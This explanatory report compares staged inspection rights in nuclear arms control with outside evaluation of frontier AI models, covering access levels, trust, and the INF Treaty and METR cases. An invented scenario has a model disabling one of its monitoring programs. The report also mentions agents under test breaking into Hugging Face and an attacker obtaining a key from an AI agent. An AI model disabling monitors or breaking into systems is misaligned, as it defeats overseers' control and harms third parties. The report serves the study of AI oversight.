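# Widening inspection rights as trust is shown, in arms control and in the evaluation of frontier AI

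## What it means to tie inspection rights to trust

Inspection lets an outside body check at first hand whether a state or a company keeps to a limit or describes a danger correctly. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts how slowly the practice took hold in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests, could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, and settled in 1963 for a partial ban that each side could check from afar with sensors and satellites. They did not open their missile bases to each other's inspectors until the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987.

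A newer form of inspection concerns frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Outside organisations test these models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, but often they can only send a model questions and read its answers. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), several AI companies committed in September 2026 to admitting *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company for a period with access like an employee's.

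In both arms control and frontier AI evaluation, the party under inspection has secrets to protect, and people often suggest starting with narrow access and widening it once trust exists. But "access" and "trust" each cover several things. In this report, the *host* is the state or company that grants access. The *inspector* is the outside body that examines the host; people who work on AI usually call it an evaluator. A *stage* is a period or level with a fixed set of rights, and a *trigger* is the condition that opens the next stage.

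### Five dimensions of an inspection right

An inspection right is an agreed entitlement to see certain places, systems, records or people, and to report on them. These rights differ in what inspectors may see, where and when they may see it, how much notice they must give, who does the inspecting, and what inspectors may publish. *Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) uses some of these distinctions to score 31 arms control agreements. Its six variables include the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, and whether inspections happen automatically or only on request.

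The most familiar parts of an inspection right are *what* can be inspected and *where*. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could visit the missile bases and support facilities that the two governments had named in an attached memorandum. These visits took place under *managed access*, meaning agreed limits that protect the host's secrets. For an AI model, "where" can mean a room at the company or a connection from the evaluator's own office. It can also mean which copy of the model the evaluator reaches, because a company may use early versions internally long before it sells a finished one.

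Even a broad inspection right can be of little use if inspectors have too little time to exercise it. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of models that may pose systemic risks. Yet Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They argue that evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

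Some treaties leave inspection to the parties, and others give it to an independent body. In AI, the company under inspection often picks its own inspector. Experts have raised this concern about both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that would exclude evaluators that AI companies own or govern, or that have other significant business with them. It would also rule out any payment that depends on the findings.

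The two fields differ most over publication. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the collapse of the INF Treaty in 2019 that governments should raise compliance disputes early and, where possible, in confidence, because public accusations harden into fixed positions. An AI evaluator usually has no such diplomatic channel and no power to impose anything, so a published report is often its main means of influence. Even so, an evaluator can be allowed to hear much more than it may publish. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, agreed to work inside OpenAI for four months in late 2026, and the blogger thezvi quotes its conditions in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless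 OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

A promise of "more access" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind. Charnock and colleagues add that one kind of access seldom makes up for the lack of another. For example, an evaluator who has the full training data but can only ask the model questions will still find it very hard to detect a flaw that shows only in the model's internal workings.

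### Kinds of access to an AI model

A frontier AI model is a large network of numbers, called weights. As it processes a question, it produces intermediate values, called activations, and then a probability for each possible next piece of text. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) borrowed three terms from software testing to describe how much of this an outsider can access. One of their examples, whether a model panders to its users' political views, illustrates all three.

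With *black-box* access, the evaluator can only query the model. For example, it can tell the model that the user is conservative and ask for an opinion, then repeat the question in a new conversation with a liberal user and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the evaluator has found a fault, but if they match, it knows only that these questions didn't reveal one.

*Grey-box* access also lets the evaluator see some of the model's internals. The evaluator might read the probabilities behind each answer, and so measure a small shift in the model's tendencies without collecting hundreds of sample answers.

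*White-box* access lets an evaluator see and modify all of a model's internals. The evaluator could train a simple program on the activations to tell which side the user had named. If the program fails, Casper and colleagues argue, this is stronger evidence against pandering than matching answers would be. However, a weak program may miss a signal that is there, and Casper and colleagues describe such methods as imperfect. White-box access also permits *fine-tuning*, which is further training on new examples. An evaluator can use it to find out whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to train away comes back.

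Much of what matters lies outside the model. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for access to code, data, documentation and internal test results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has used this kind of access to review Anthropic's reports. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), its staff read non-public material behind Anthropic's argument that a particular catastrophic risk was very low, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support the claim. In an earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR also sent the company written questions and interviewed key employees.

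Researchers define these access labels differently. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning under white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data under grey-box. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, count training data and development documents as part of white-box access. It would help an evaluator offered "grey-box access" to ask what it includes.

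A host can also give inspectors deeper access without a matching increase in risk. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors run any analysis they like on a model through an interface that prevents them from copying its weights. A company could then give auditors deep access while relying less on their good conduct.

### The host's trust and the inspector's trust

The *host's trust* is its confidence that the inspector will not leak, spy or exceed its remit. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts, with financial support from Google, which is itself a host. They grouped the risks to AI companies into seven categories, ranging from theft of the model to login credentials that still work after the evaluation ends. An inspector can address such risks with its own security measures. METR (2026) describes automated checks on its computers, escalation of security alerts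 left unresolved after 12 hours, and security tests and audits at least once a year. These measures are evidence about METR and don't show whether any company's model is safe.

The *inspector's trust* is its confidence that the host complies and hides nothing important. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) warn that a company might submit one version of a model for testing and release another, since the version that does best in a safety test may not be the one that sells best. They suggest giving each version a unique identifier, which need not disclose anything else about it. Evaluators also have secrets, such as their test questions. If the company records these and trains its next model on them, the test loses its value.

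The same paper states the conflict in set notation, which helps to show how the two kinds of trust differ. Let *P* be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private, and *R* the information that the evaluator requires. There is a privacy problem whenever the two sets overlap (*P* ∩ *R* ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual if the owner also requires something that the evaluator wants to keep private. Either kind of trust can reduce the overlap. A host that trusts its inspector has less to withhold, so *P* shrinks and the host can offer more access. *R* shrinks when the inspector trusts the host, because the inspector has less to check and so needs less access.

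"Widen access once trust is shown" is therefore ambiguous. Suppose an evaluator has worked with a company for a year, has leaked nothing and has found nothing wrong. The company now has a reason to offer more access because the evaluator kept its information secure, but the evaluator has a reason to ask for less if it accepts the year's clean results. A workable agreement would have to specify who must trust whom and what demonstrates that trust, such as a security audit, a completed review, a declaration that inspectors have confirmed, or a period without an incident.

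### Four schemes

Once the trigger is explicit, the proposals fall into four broad schemes.

| Scheme | Trigger for a change in access | Who controls the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Access widens with trust | The host judges that the inspector has protected its secrets and stayed within its remit | Usually the host |
| Access is full at the outset and shrinks with trust | A baseline inspection and later checks turn up no discrepancy | The inspector, who must agree to give up rights |
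| Access is fixed by rule, date or risk | A date arrives, or a measured risk passes a threshold | Whoever wrote the rule and, in practice, whoever measures the risk |
| Access widens on suspicion | Someone presents grounds for suspecting a violation | The inspector or another party to the agreement, unless the host or a panel can refuse |

Gradual widening depends on the host's trust in the inspector. Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator access are close to this model, since a completed review may lead the company to consider granting more access. A scheme that starts with full access depends on the inspector's trust in the host. It requires a *baseline inspection*, an early, broad inspection that records what exists so that inspectors can measure later changes. Arms control inspection quotas that fell over the years are a partial precedent, although a quota that falls on dates set in advance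 follows a fixed rule rather than trust.

Fixed rules are meant to set inspection rights without relying on trust. For example, Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access may suit a minor update to an existing model, grey-box access a significant jump in capability, and white-box access a model whose release depends on the results of the evaluation. But they leave companies to weigh the risk and choose the level, so the host still has a good deal of control. Widening inspection rights on suspicion corresponds to what arms controllers call a *challenge inspection*, which an inspector or another party demands at short notice because it suspects a violation.

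### One case under each scheme

An invented case illustrates the differences. In January a company completes the first usable version of a new model and starts using it to work on the company's own code. It plans to sell the model from July. An outside evaluator wants to know whether the model ever acts against its operators. In March the model switches off one of the fourteen programs that monitor it. An engineer restarts the program, notes the incident in an internal log and gives it no further thought. The company continues training the model, and the version for sale in July never does anything similar in tests.

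Under gradual widening, the evaluator starts in January with black-box access and may publish only with the company's approval. It finds no problems and leaks nothing. In May the company decides the evaluator is reliable, opens the logs and allows interviews with engineers. The evaluator reads the March entry about two months late, but still before the sale. If the company had scheduled its decision for August, customers would already have been using the model by then.

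If access is full at the outset, the evaluator sees logs, internals and staff from January and spends the first weeks recording which versions exist, who uses them, and which fourteen monitors should be running. It could then learn of the March incident within days, but this depends on how quickly its access shrinks. If the evaluator gives up daily access on 1 March because the first two months were quiet, and accepts a sample of the logs each quarter instead, it will notice the missing monitor only if the sample includes the right day. The company will also have shown everything to people it had never worked with.

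Now suppose a rule grants an evaluator 20 business days of grey-box access, with a set list of documents, before the release of any model that scores above a certain mark on a test of hacking ability. The company runs the test in May. The evaluator gets access in June only if the model scores above the mark, regardless of whether the two sides trust each other. Even then, it learns what happened in March only if the list includes incident logs.

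Under the last scheme, the evaluator has black-box access and may demand the logs at two days' notice if it can state grounds for suspicion. In March it has no grounds, because the model's answers look normal and the evidence that would justify a demand is in the log it may not yet read. But if the engineer told the evaluator what happened, the evaluator would have the log within days, much sooner than under gradual widening.

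### Where the positions divide

In the case of gradual widening, the evaluator's clean findings from January to May were accurate but uninformative, because the incident was in a place it could not see. The two sides perhaps disagree most deeply about how much a clean record proves when the inspector has had only limited access. Those who would start small need the early stages to be a reasonable guide to the later ones, at least for the inspector's conduct, while those who want full access first doubt that the early stages are any guide to the host's conduct.

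Full access may also have a weakness. An evaluator who saw everything in January and found it in order may read the March log less carefully, or may have grown friendly with the engineer who wrote it. But the same evaluator may be the only outsider who knows that there should be fourteen monitors. Whether early familiarity weakens or strengthens scrutiny depends on how people behave, and cannot be deduced from the logic of the schemes.

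The harm done by delaying wider access depends on when the danger arises. If the danger arises at release, a few months of narrow access beforehand do little harm. In July 2026, however, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo was seeking to become an embedded evaluator, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the point about timing does not depend on its motives.

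The remaining question is who decides when the next stage opens. If the host decides, it can delay until the model is on sale without ever refusing outright, while an inspector with the same power can demand secrets it doesn't need. A third party could decide instead, if both sides accept its judgement and it can see enough to form one.

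## The case for starting small

People who favour a small first stage usually start with the risk that inspection poses to the host. An inspector who enters a missile factory to look for a banned type of missile also sees the permitted types, and a host that does not yet know whether to trust the inspector may refuse entry. Demanding full access at the outset can therefore result in no access. A small stage puts less at risk, and both sides may learn from it whether a larger one is safe.

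### Inspection reveals more than compliance

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, when a limit could preserve the balance of power between them for less money. A state can prove that it complies by letting the other side look wherever it wants, so fear of secret cheating doesn't explain why such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse to allow this because inspectors would also learn things that help in a conflict.

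In their model, two states have a dispute to settle. One, the host, may arm. The other, the inspector, can offer a settlement or respond, at some loss to itself, by attacking or building weapons of its own. In each period the host chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to invest secretly in weapons. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and both states then know about it. If it fails, the inspector detects the attempt with probability τ. Opening up raises τ, but it can also improve the inspector's prospects in a conflict.

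Any deal must meet a *transparency requirement*: cheating must be likely enough to come to light. Let *S* be what the two sides save by having a deal. Let *T* be the host's expected gain from trying to arm for one period, after the cost of trying, and let δ be the weight that both sides give to the next period compared with this one. A deal can keep the host from cheating only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ *T*

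The bracketed term is the probability that an attempt comes to light, either because it succeeds or because the inspector detects it. As an invented example, suppose λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Then τ must be at least one third if *T* is 4, and at least two thirds if *T* is 7.

The deal must also meet a *security requirement*, which sets a ceiling on monitoring. Inspectors must not learn so much that their government would do better to exploit the information than to keep the deal. Suppose monitoring reaches that point at τ = 0.5. The less tempted host can then accept any level between a third and a half. For the more tempted host, no level is both revealing enough and safe enough, so there is no deal. (In the full model openness can also change *S* and *T*, which this example holds constant.)

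Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether the host was complying, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. How much else it reveals depends on what the host keeps near the inspected sites. A ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs requires inspectors in a few large industrial plants, but a ban on turning that material into bombs could require them at many military bases, because the work is small in scale and easy to disguise as tests of ordinary explosives.

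Iraq is their most serious example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was seeking Saddam Hussein's overthrow, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough search had to include them, but he also lived there. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

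The same case shows the risk of narrow access. For years after the Gulf War, Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme, which came to light only after Saddam's son-in-law defected. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a host is protecting its leader or hiding a weapon.

Hosts may also fear what inspections would reveal to their allies. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty worried that inspections would show how far its stocks of war material had run down. France relied on a British guarantee against German attack, and British ministers feared that the guarantee would lose its value once the French knew how weak Britain was.

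This argument supports limiting access more directly than it supports widening it. Each state in the model knows from the start what the other could gain from a conflict, so the host would learn nothing new about the inspector from a year of well-behaved inspection. The case for starting small also needs a reason to think that a limited stage of inspection shows whom to trust with broader access.

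### How small stakes sort partners

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long partnership in which each side is unsure about the other. The partners set the stakes together, and each then decides alone whether to cooperate or betray. If the stakes start high, one betrayal can be ruinous, and cautious partners may never begin.

The remedy is to start with low stakes and raise them over time. According to the grant database Grantome's summary of Watson's research project, a party that would not benefit from long-term cooperation may then cheat early, while it can do little damage. The victim can end the partnership. A partner that has not cheated is more likely to be reliable, so the two can risk more.

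Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* studies the most efficient equilibria, where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that neither partner can gain by abandoning alone. In these equilibria the partners generally start small, and their behaviour quickly distinguishes the reliable from the unreliable. Two reliable partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were about each other at first. Watson's 1999 paper addresses the worry that partners might abandon a slow schedule as soon as they had good news about each other. It imposes a strong condition on renegotiation that only one equilibrium meets, and in that equilibrium the partners start small.

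The pace at which access widens matters because a dishonest inspector has no reason to cheat early if it can gain more by waiting. Suppose an inspector could sell what it learns in the first stage for 10 and what it learns in the next for 30. Because the agreement may end before then, it values the later sale at half, or 15, so it behaves well for now. If the later sale would bring only 16, waiting would be worth 8 and the inspector would sell at once. The host therefore needs to raise the stakes slowly enough that an impatient inspector would cheat early, while the stakes are low, though a patient spy may still build up a good record on purpose.

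The host must also be able to find out about a betrayal. In *Building rational cooperation on their own*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson report an experiment in which subjects played the prisoner's dilemma twice and learned to start small. In this game, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players can tell from their own payoffs that a partner has betrayed them, but a company may never learn that an evaluator described its training methods to a rival.

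A trial stage can test competence as well as motives. Rauch and Watson (1999), in *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment*, study firms that place a trial order or run a pilot project with a firm in a less developed country to find out whether that firm can handle a large project. An AI company has a similar reason to test an evaluator's competence, since even an honest evaluator can lose the company's secrets if its computer security is poor.

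### Small concessions before any agreement

Watson's partners have at least agreed to deal with each other, but the psychologist Charles Osgood looked for a way to begin when two rivals could agree on almost nothing. In October 1961 he argued that the arms race itself gave grounds for hope, because each side was already used to answering the other's moves. "Every move in the cold war induces a corresponding military reaction," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). A friendly step might likewise bring a friendly reply.

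Osgood named his strategy Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. One side takes a conciliatory step without waiting for a treaty. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the step should be small and reversible enough to leave that side secure, but large and clear enough to convince the adversary that something has really changed. If the adversary makes a comparable concession, the next step can be bigger. President Kennedy knew Osgood's 1962 book, and the Belfer Center connects it with an initiative he took in 1963.

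Osgood's steps suit inspection less well than they suit some other concessions. A government that has suspended its weapons tests can resume them if its rival doesn't respond. But it cannot make an inspector forget the layout of a missile base, and a company cannot recall a training method once a competitor knows it. The host therefore has to reveal little when it first grants access, even if it can withdraw that access later.

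### Inspection first or disarmament first

While Osgood was writing, American and Soviet negotiators were stuck because each side wanted the other to take the first risk. In Geneva on 15 March 1962, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, offered to accept any Western proposals on control if the West would accept Soviet proposals on general and complete disarmament. His offer is quoted in an editor's note to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*. America's senior military officers were convinced that disarmament would endanger the United States unless inspectors could see the weapons a country kept as well as those it gave up, as they wrote in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*.

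One solution was to keep both the cut and the inspection small. In another exchange from the Cold War talks published by the U.S. State Department, the American delegation explained why it had proposed only a moderate first reduction, to 2.5 million men under arms. It considered adequate inspection essential to any disarmament commitment, but it knew that the Soviet Union did not want comprehensive inspection at the start. The delegation was prepared to negotiate further if both sides carried out the first cut, the partial inspection worked satisfactorily, and the essential states joined the treaty. These conditions formed a trigger in the sense used earlier.

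Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, suggested dividing disarmament and inspection by territory. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control*, he described the Soviet position as inspection in proportion to disarmament, so that a ten per cent cut in arms would bring an equal increase in inspection. But watching a country destroy a tenth of its weapons doesn't show the other side how many remain. Under Sohn's plan, each country would distribute its arms among ten territories, and the other country would choose one territory for total disarmament under full control. Inspectors would then see everything in that territory, including any undeclared weapons, but nothing in the other nine.

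Even a small sample puts a cheating host at risk of being caught, because the host does not know which zones the inspectors will choose. Suppose a country hides weapons in three of its ten zones, and inspectors find whatever is in a zone they open. If they open one zone at random, they have a 30% chance of catching the violation. With two zones the chance is 53%, and with five it is 92%. So the inspectors' knowledge can grow much faster than the host's exposure.

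The United States proposed a version of this idea on 18 April 1962. Its plan for general and complete disarmament had three stages and suggested "progressive zonal inspection of selected areas", according to The Press' *New Arms Plan* (1962). The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) set out the treaty behind Kennedy's call "to advance together step by step, stage by stage". Deciding when to move from one stage to the next evidently remained difficult, since the American delegation submitted an amendment on the procedures for doing so in November. The United Nations circulated the amendment to member states in *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962).

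An American interagency group found practical problems with zonal inspection. Most of the inspectors would have to watch transport, to stop a country from moving illegal weapons out of a zone before anyone could search it. Guarding every zone boundary would take too many people, so the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Inspection Study Group* proposed sealing only the chosen zone, perhaps by halting outgoing traffic for a few hours and watching from the air. The group also warned that a country might draw the zones to its own advantage.

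The group's advice on sampling is relevant to every staged scheme. Inspectors could save effort by checking only the critical points in a weapon's production or handling, but the group insisted that no agreement should confine them to those points, because a host could then evade it. Inspectors would keep broad rights and use them sparingly, rather than hold narrow rights that might be widened later. The superpowers never agreed on general and complete disarmament, so nobody found out whether zonal inspection would have worked.

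Later practice offers some support for starting small. Baker (2023) reviewed the history in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and found that all the strongest systems of nuclear verification followed weaker ones. International inspection to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons began with research reactors and grew to cover all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones, where the stakes were higher. Baker recommends building a limited system for AI treaties first, partly so that governments and companies can learn whether they can tolerate inspection while the stakes are low.

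However, the order of events does not show that trust caused the widening. Baker also reports that the weaker systems missed some major violations, and that Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments greatly strengthened the system in response, so in this case access widened because inspectors had seen too little.

### A rule for opening a stage

A simple calculation shows how a cautious host might decide. Let *q* be the chance that the inspector misuses access, *B* the host's gain from an honest inspection and *L* its loss from misuse. The host gains *B* with probability 1 − *q* and loses *L* with probability *q*, so opening the stage is worthwhile on average if

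(1 − *q*)*B* − *qL* > 0, which is the same as *q* < *B*/(*B* + *L*)

The figures below are invented, but they show how fast the limit falls when the possible loss grows faster than the gain.

| What the stage opens | *B* | *L* | Highest acceptable *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from an unreleased model | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Internal incident logs | 2 | 18 | 10% |
| Records of how the company trains its models | 3 | 97 | 3% |

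A company that puts the chance of misuse at 8% would open the logs but not the training records. It could think the evaluator is probably honest and still find 8% too high for the training records, where more is at stake. This is the best argument for making access depend on a record of good conduct, because the same level of trust can be enough for one stage but not for the next.

The rule treats each stage in isolation, but Watson's partners also learn from the early stages. Suppose full access has a gain of *B* = 1 and a possible loss of *L* = 4, and the host thinks there is a 50% chance of misuse. Under the rule it should refuse, because the limit is 20%. Suppose it instead offers a trial at a fraction *s* of the full size, with a gain of *s* and a possible loss of 4*s*. If the inspector proves reliable, a full stage follows, with a further gain of 1. The expected value is 0.5(*s* + 1)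 − 0.5(4*s*), or 0.5 − 1.5*s*, which is positive for any trial smaller than a third of full access. A host too suspicious to grant full access can therefore still expect to gain from a small enough trial, provided that a bad inspector would misuse it and the host would notice.

Outsiders should be wary of this calculation for two reasons. First, nobody has a good estimate of *q* for AI evaluators, so a company that wants to delay the last stage in the table can do so by putting the risk at 4%. Second, *B* includes only the host's own gain. If an inspection of the training records would also be worth 30 to the public, the total gain would be 33 and the limit about 25%. A company can therefore follow the rule correctly and still refuse an inspection that would be well worth the risk for the company and the public combined.

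### Companies' fear of leaks and evaluators' own security

Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared findings might leak trade secrets, Reuters reported in October 2026. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Coe and Vaynman found the same problem at missile factories. Even the widest access Anthropic has granted excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models.

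An evaluator that works with several companies holds secrets from all of them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). It also received non-public information, such as how the companies used these models internally. A thief who got into METR's most sensitive files might learn about four competitors at once. So *q* has to include theft and carelessness as well as dishonesty.

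METR takes many precautions against that risk. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which company made the model. Only the researchers who work on an evaluation can query the model or see its answers. New employees practise responding to awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a revealing meeting title on a room-booking display, or a bet on a public prediction market about something they know from work. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model can reveal information.

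Even so, METR had two security incidents within a few months (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal rented server, through an app that AI had helped write. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked one of the agents for the key to METR's account with a model developer, got it, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR did not notice at first, partly because its evaluations often use models heavily and partly because the developer had provided the credits for free.

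In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a route into a database of unpublished results, which by mistake included some data from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. The attackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no indication that they discovered the flaw or saw any non-public data.

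This is METR's own account, although an outside consultancy, Calif, validated its findings on the March theft. The incidents give some support for expanding access in steps. The researcher whose server the attacker entered had no access to sensitive material, and the stolen key worked only for public models, so the limits on that person's access kept the loss small. In May, however, the barrier between sensitive and ordinary data failed. Neither case involved a dishonest evaluator, so years of honourable conduct would not have revealed either weakness, though a security test might have.

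### Reducing the loss without waiting

Critics of gradual widening can accept the rule and still object to the waiting. The limit depends on *L* as well as *B*, and a host can reduce *L* without learning anything new about the inspector. For the training records, *B* = 3 and *L* = 97. If safeguards cut the possible loss to 12, the limit rises from 3% to 20%, and a company that puts the risk at 8% could open the records at once.

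The negotiations for the INF Treaty followed this pattern. In the first round, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, as Coe and Vaynman recount, American negotiators narrowed their request to a single production facility and devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the others. Soviet leaders decided that their military had exaggerated the danger of inspection. Neither change required a long record of successful smaller inspections.

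AI companies have similar means. Reuters reported that six METR employees now work at Anthropic, using the company's hardware and office space. At least some of the sensitive material can therefore stay on machines that Anthropic controls. The arrangement became public about six weeks after METR described its security incidents, which suggests that Anthropic did not see them as a reason to keep METR out. For other kinds of work, a protected computing environment called a secure enclave could provide the copy-proof access that Casper and colleagues describe.

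Legal safeguards are weaker against the largest losses. A contract can forbid disclosure and make the evaluator pay for a breach, which deters misuse and so reduces *q*. But compensation cannot exceed what the evaluator has. METR's *Updates* report that it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. A leading AI company might value its training methods at far more, and a court cannot make a competitor forget them once they have been disclosed.

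Another reason to start small is to test whether the safeguards work. METR had designed its systems to keep sensitive data separate, but some of it still ended up in the wrong database. Such a mistake would expose far fewer of a host's secrets in a small first stage than if the host had relied on a new safeguard to open everything at once. But such a test may need only a few weeks and a competent attacker, so it doesn't give a host a reason to delay the next stage for a year.

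## The case for full access at the outset

A host that widens access gradually protects its secrets but keeps inspectors ignorant in the meantime. Advocates of full access at the outset believe this ignorance does lasting damage, for three reasons. Inspectors who never saw the starting point cannot tell what has changed since. A host with something to hide gains most from hiding it early, while it can still move or destroy the evidence. And a host that controls the pace can stop widening access at whatever stage suits it.

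If these premises hold, inspectors should start with their broadest rights and give some up as they come to trust the host. "Full" access can still be managed access, so it need not be unlimited.

### What a baseline makes possible

Suppose two countries agree to destroy a type of missile, and a year later inspectors count 300 at one country's bases. By itself, the count doesn't tell them whether the country is complying. But if they counted 1,000 at the start and have since watched workers destroy 700, then 300 is the right number. Let *B* be the number of missiles at the baseline inspection, *D* the number that inspectors have seen workers destroy, and *N* the number they find now. If the country has built no more and hidden none,

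*B* − *D* − *N* = 0

A positive result means that missiles are missing, and a negative result means that the country has acquired more. Inspectors cannot calculate the result without *B*.

The published figures for the INF Treaty show that each side destroyed as many missiles as it had declared. When the treaty took effect in June 1988, the Soviet Union declared 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, according to an official history of the inspections, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The National Security Archive (2019) reports that the Soviet Union went on to destroy 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, and the United States 677 and 169.

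However, the sum cannot reveal what a host hid before the baseline. If a country hides 50 missiles beforehand, *B* is too low by 50 and every later count will still balance. A baseline makes later cheating harder, which gives a dishonest host a strong reason to cheat before it is set. Inspectors therefore need to look for undeclared items before the host has had much time to prepare.

### Evidence that disappears

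The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. The IAEA (2025) reported undeclared nuclear material at three places in Iran that it linked to a secret programme, which lasted until the early 2000s. Two decades later, it still had no credible explanation for the material. Iran had since cleaned up sites, though some signs of the material remained, and had excluded experienced inspectors. These actions made it much harder to establish that Iran's nuclear work was entirely peaceful.

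The INF Treaty left less opportunity for this kind of concealment by requiring early missile counts. Each government listed its missiles as of 1 November 1987, five weeks before the signing, and updated the list when the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988. A government that removed missiles over the winter would have had to explain the difference between the two lists.

Evidence at an AI company can disappear without any dishonesty. The company may delete old logs to save space or replace an early version of a model, and the engineer who remembers an incident may leave. At a hypothetical loss rate of a tenth of the remaining evidence each month, 53% would be left after six months and 28% after a year.

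But this is a reason to preserve evidence early, not necessarily for inspectors to read it at once. A company could keep its logs and old models intact while it decides whether to trust an evaluator. Each week it could also give the evaluator a digital fingerprint of the logs, a short code that reveals nothing about their contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. These steps would weaken the argument for immediate access but not remove it. A fingerprint cannot show whether the company recorded everything, and an evaluator who reads about a danger a year later cannot help prevent it.

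### One package or several stages

This invented numerical example illustrates the host's power to stop widening access partway. A company gains public credibility from each kind of access, but it has the most to lose from the most revealing kind.

| Access | Gain to the company | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model | 5 | 1 |
| The model's internals | 3 | 2 |
| Incident logs and interviews | 1 | 4 |

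If the company can choose one stage at a time, it will open the first two, for a net gain of 5, and keep the logs closed. If an evaluator offers only the whole package, the company gains 9 and loses 7 by accepting. That net gain of 2 is less than it would get by stopping after two stages, but more than it would get by refusing. So an evaluator who demands everything at once can get access to logs that gradual widening would never have reached.

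The same demand can also fail completely. If the company's loss from sharing the logs is 7 instead of 4, its total loss from the package is 10 and its gain is 9. The company refuses, and the evaluator gets neither of the two kinds of access it could have had. The tactic also requires an evaluator who is able to walk away. Outside evaluators of AI models mostly work by invitation, so a company that dislikes the package can often invite somebody else. A government that made the package a condition of releasing a model would be in a much stronger position.

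### How the INF Treaty began

The superpowers began on-site inspection of missiles without a trial stage. They had verified their missile agreements of the 1970s entirely from a distance, as Mayhew and colleagues recount. Then, between 1 July and 29 August 1988, their inspectors visited all 130 Soviet and 31 American sites that the INF Treaty opened to baseline inspection.

An American officer said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities* that the purpose of the first inspections was "basically to count and record". Inspectors could examine an entire site, including the inside of any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold a banned item. If their count did not match the host's declaration, the declaration had to be corrected. The official history describes these first months as the most intensive of the treaty, and the Soviet side held mock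 inspections to prepare.

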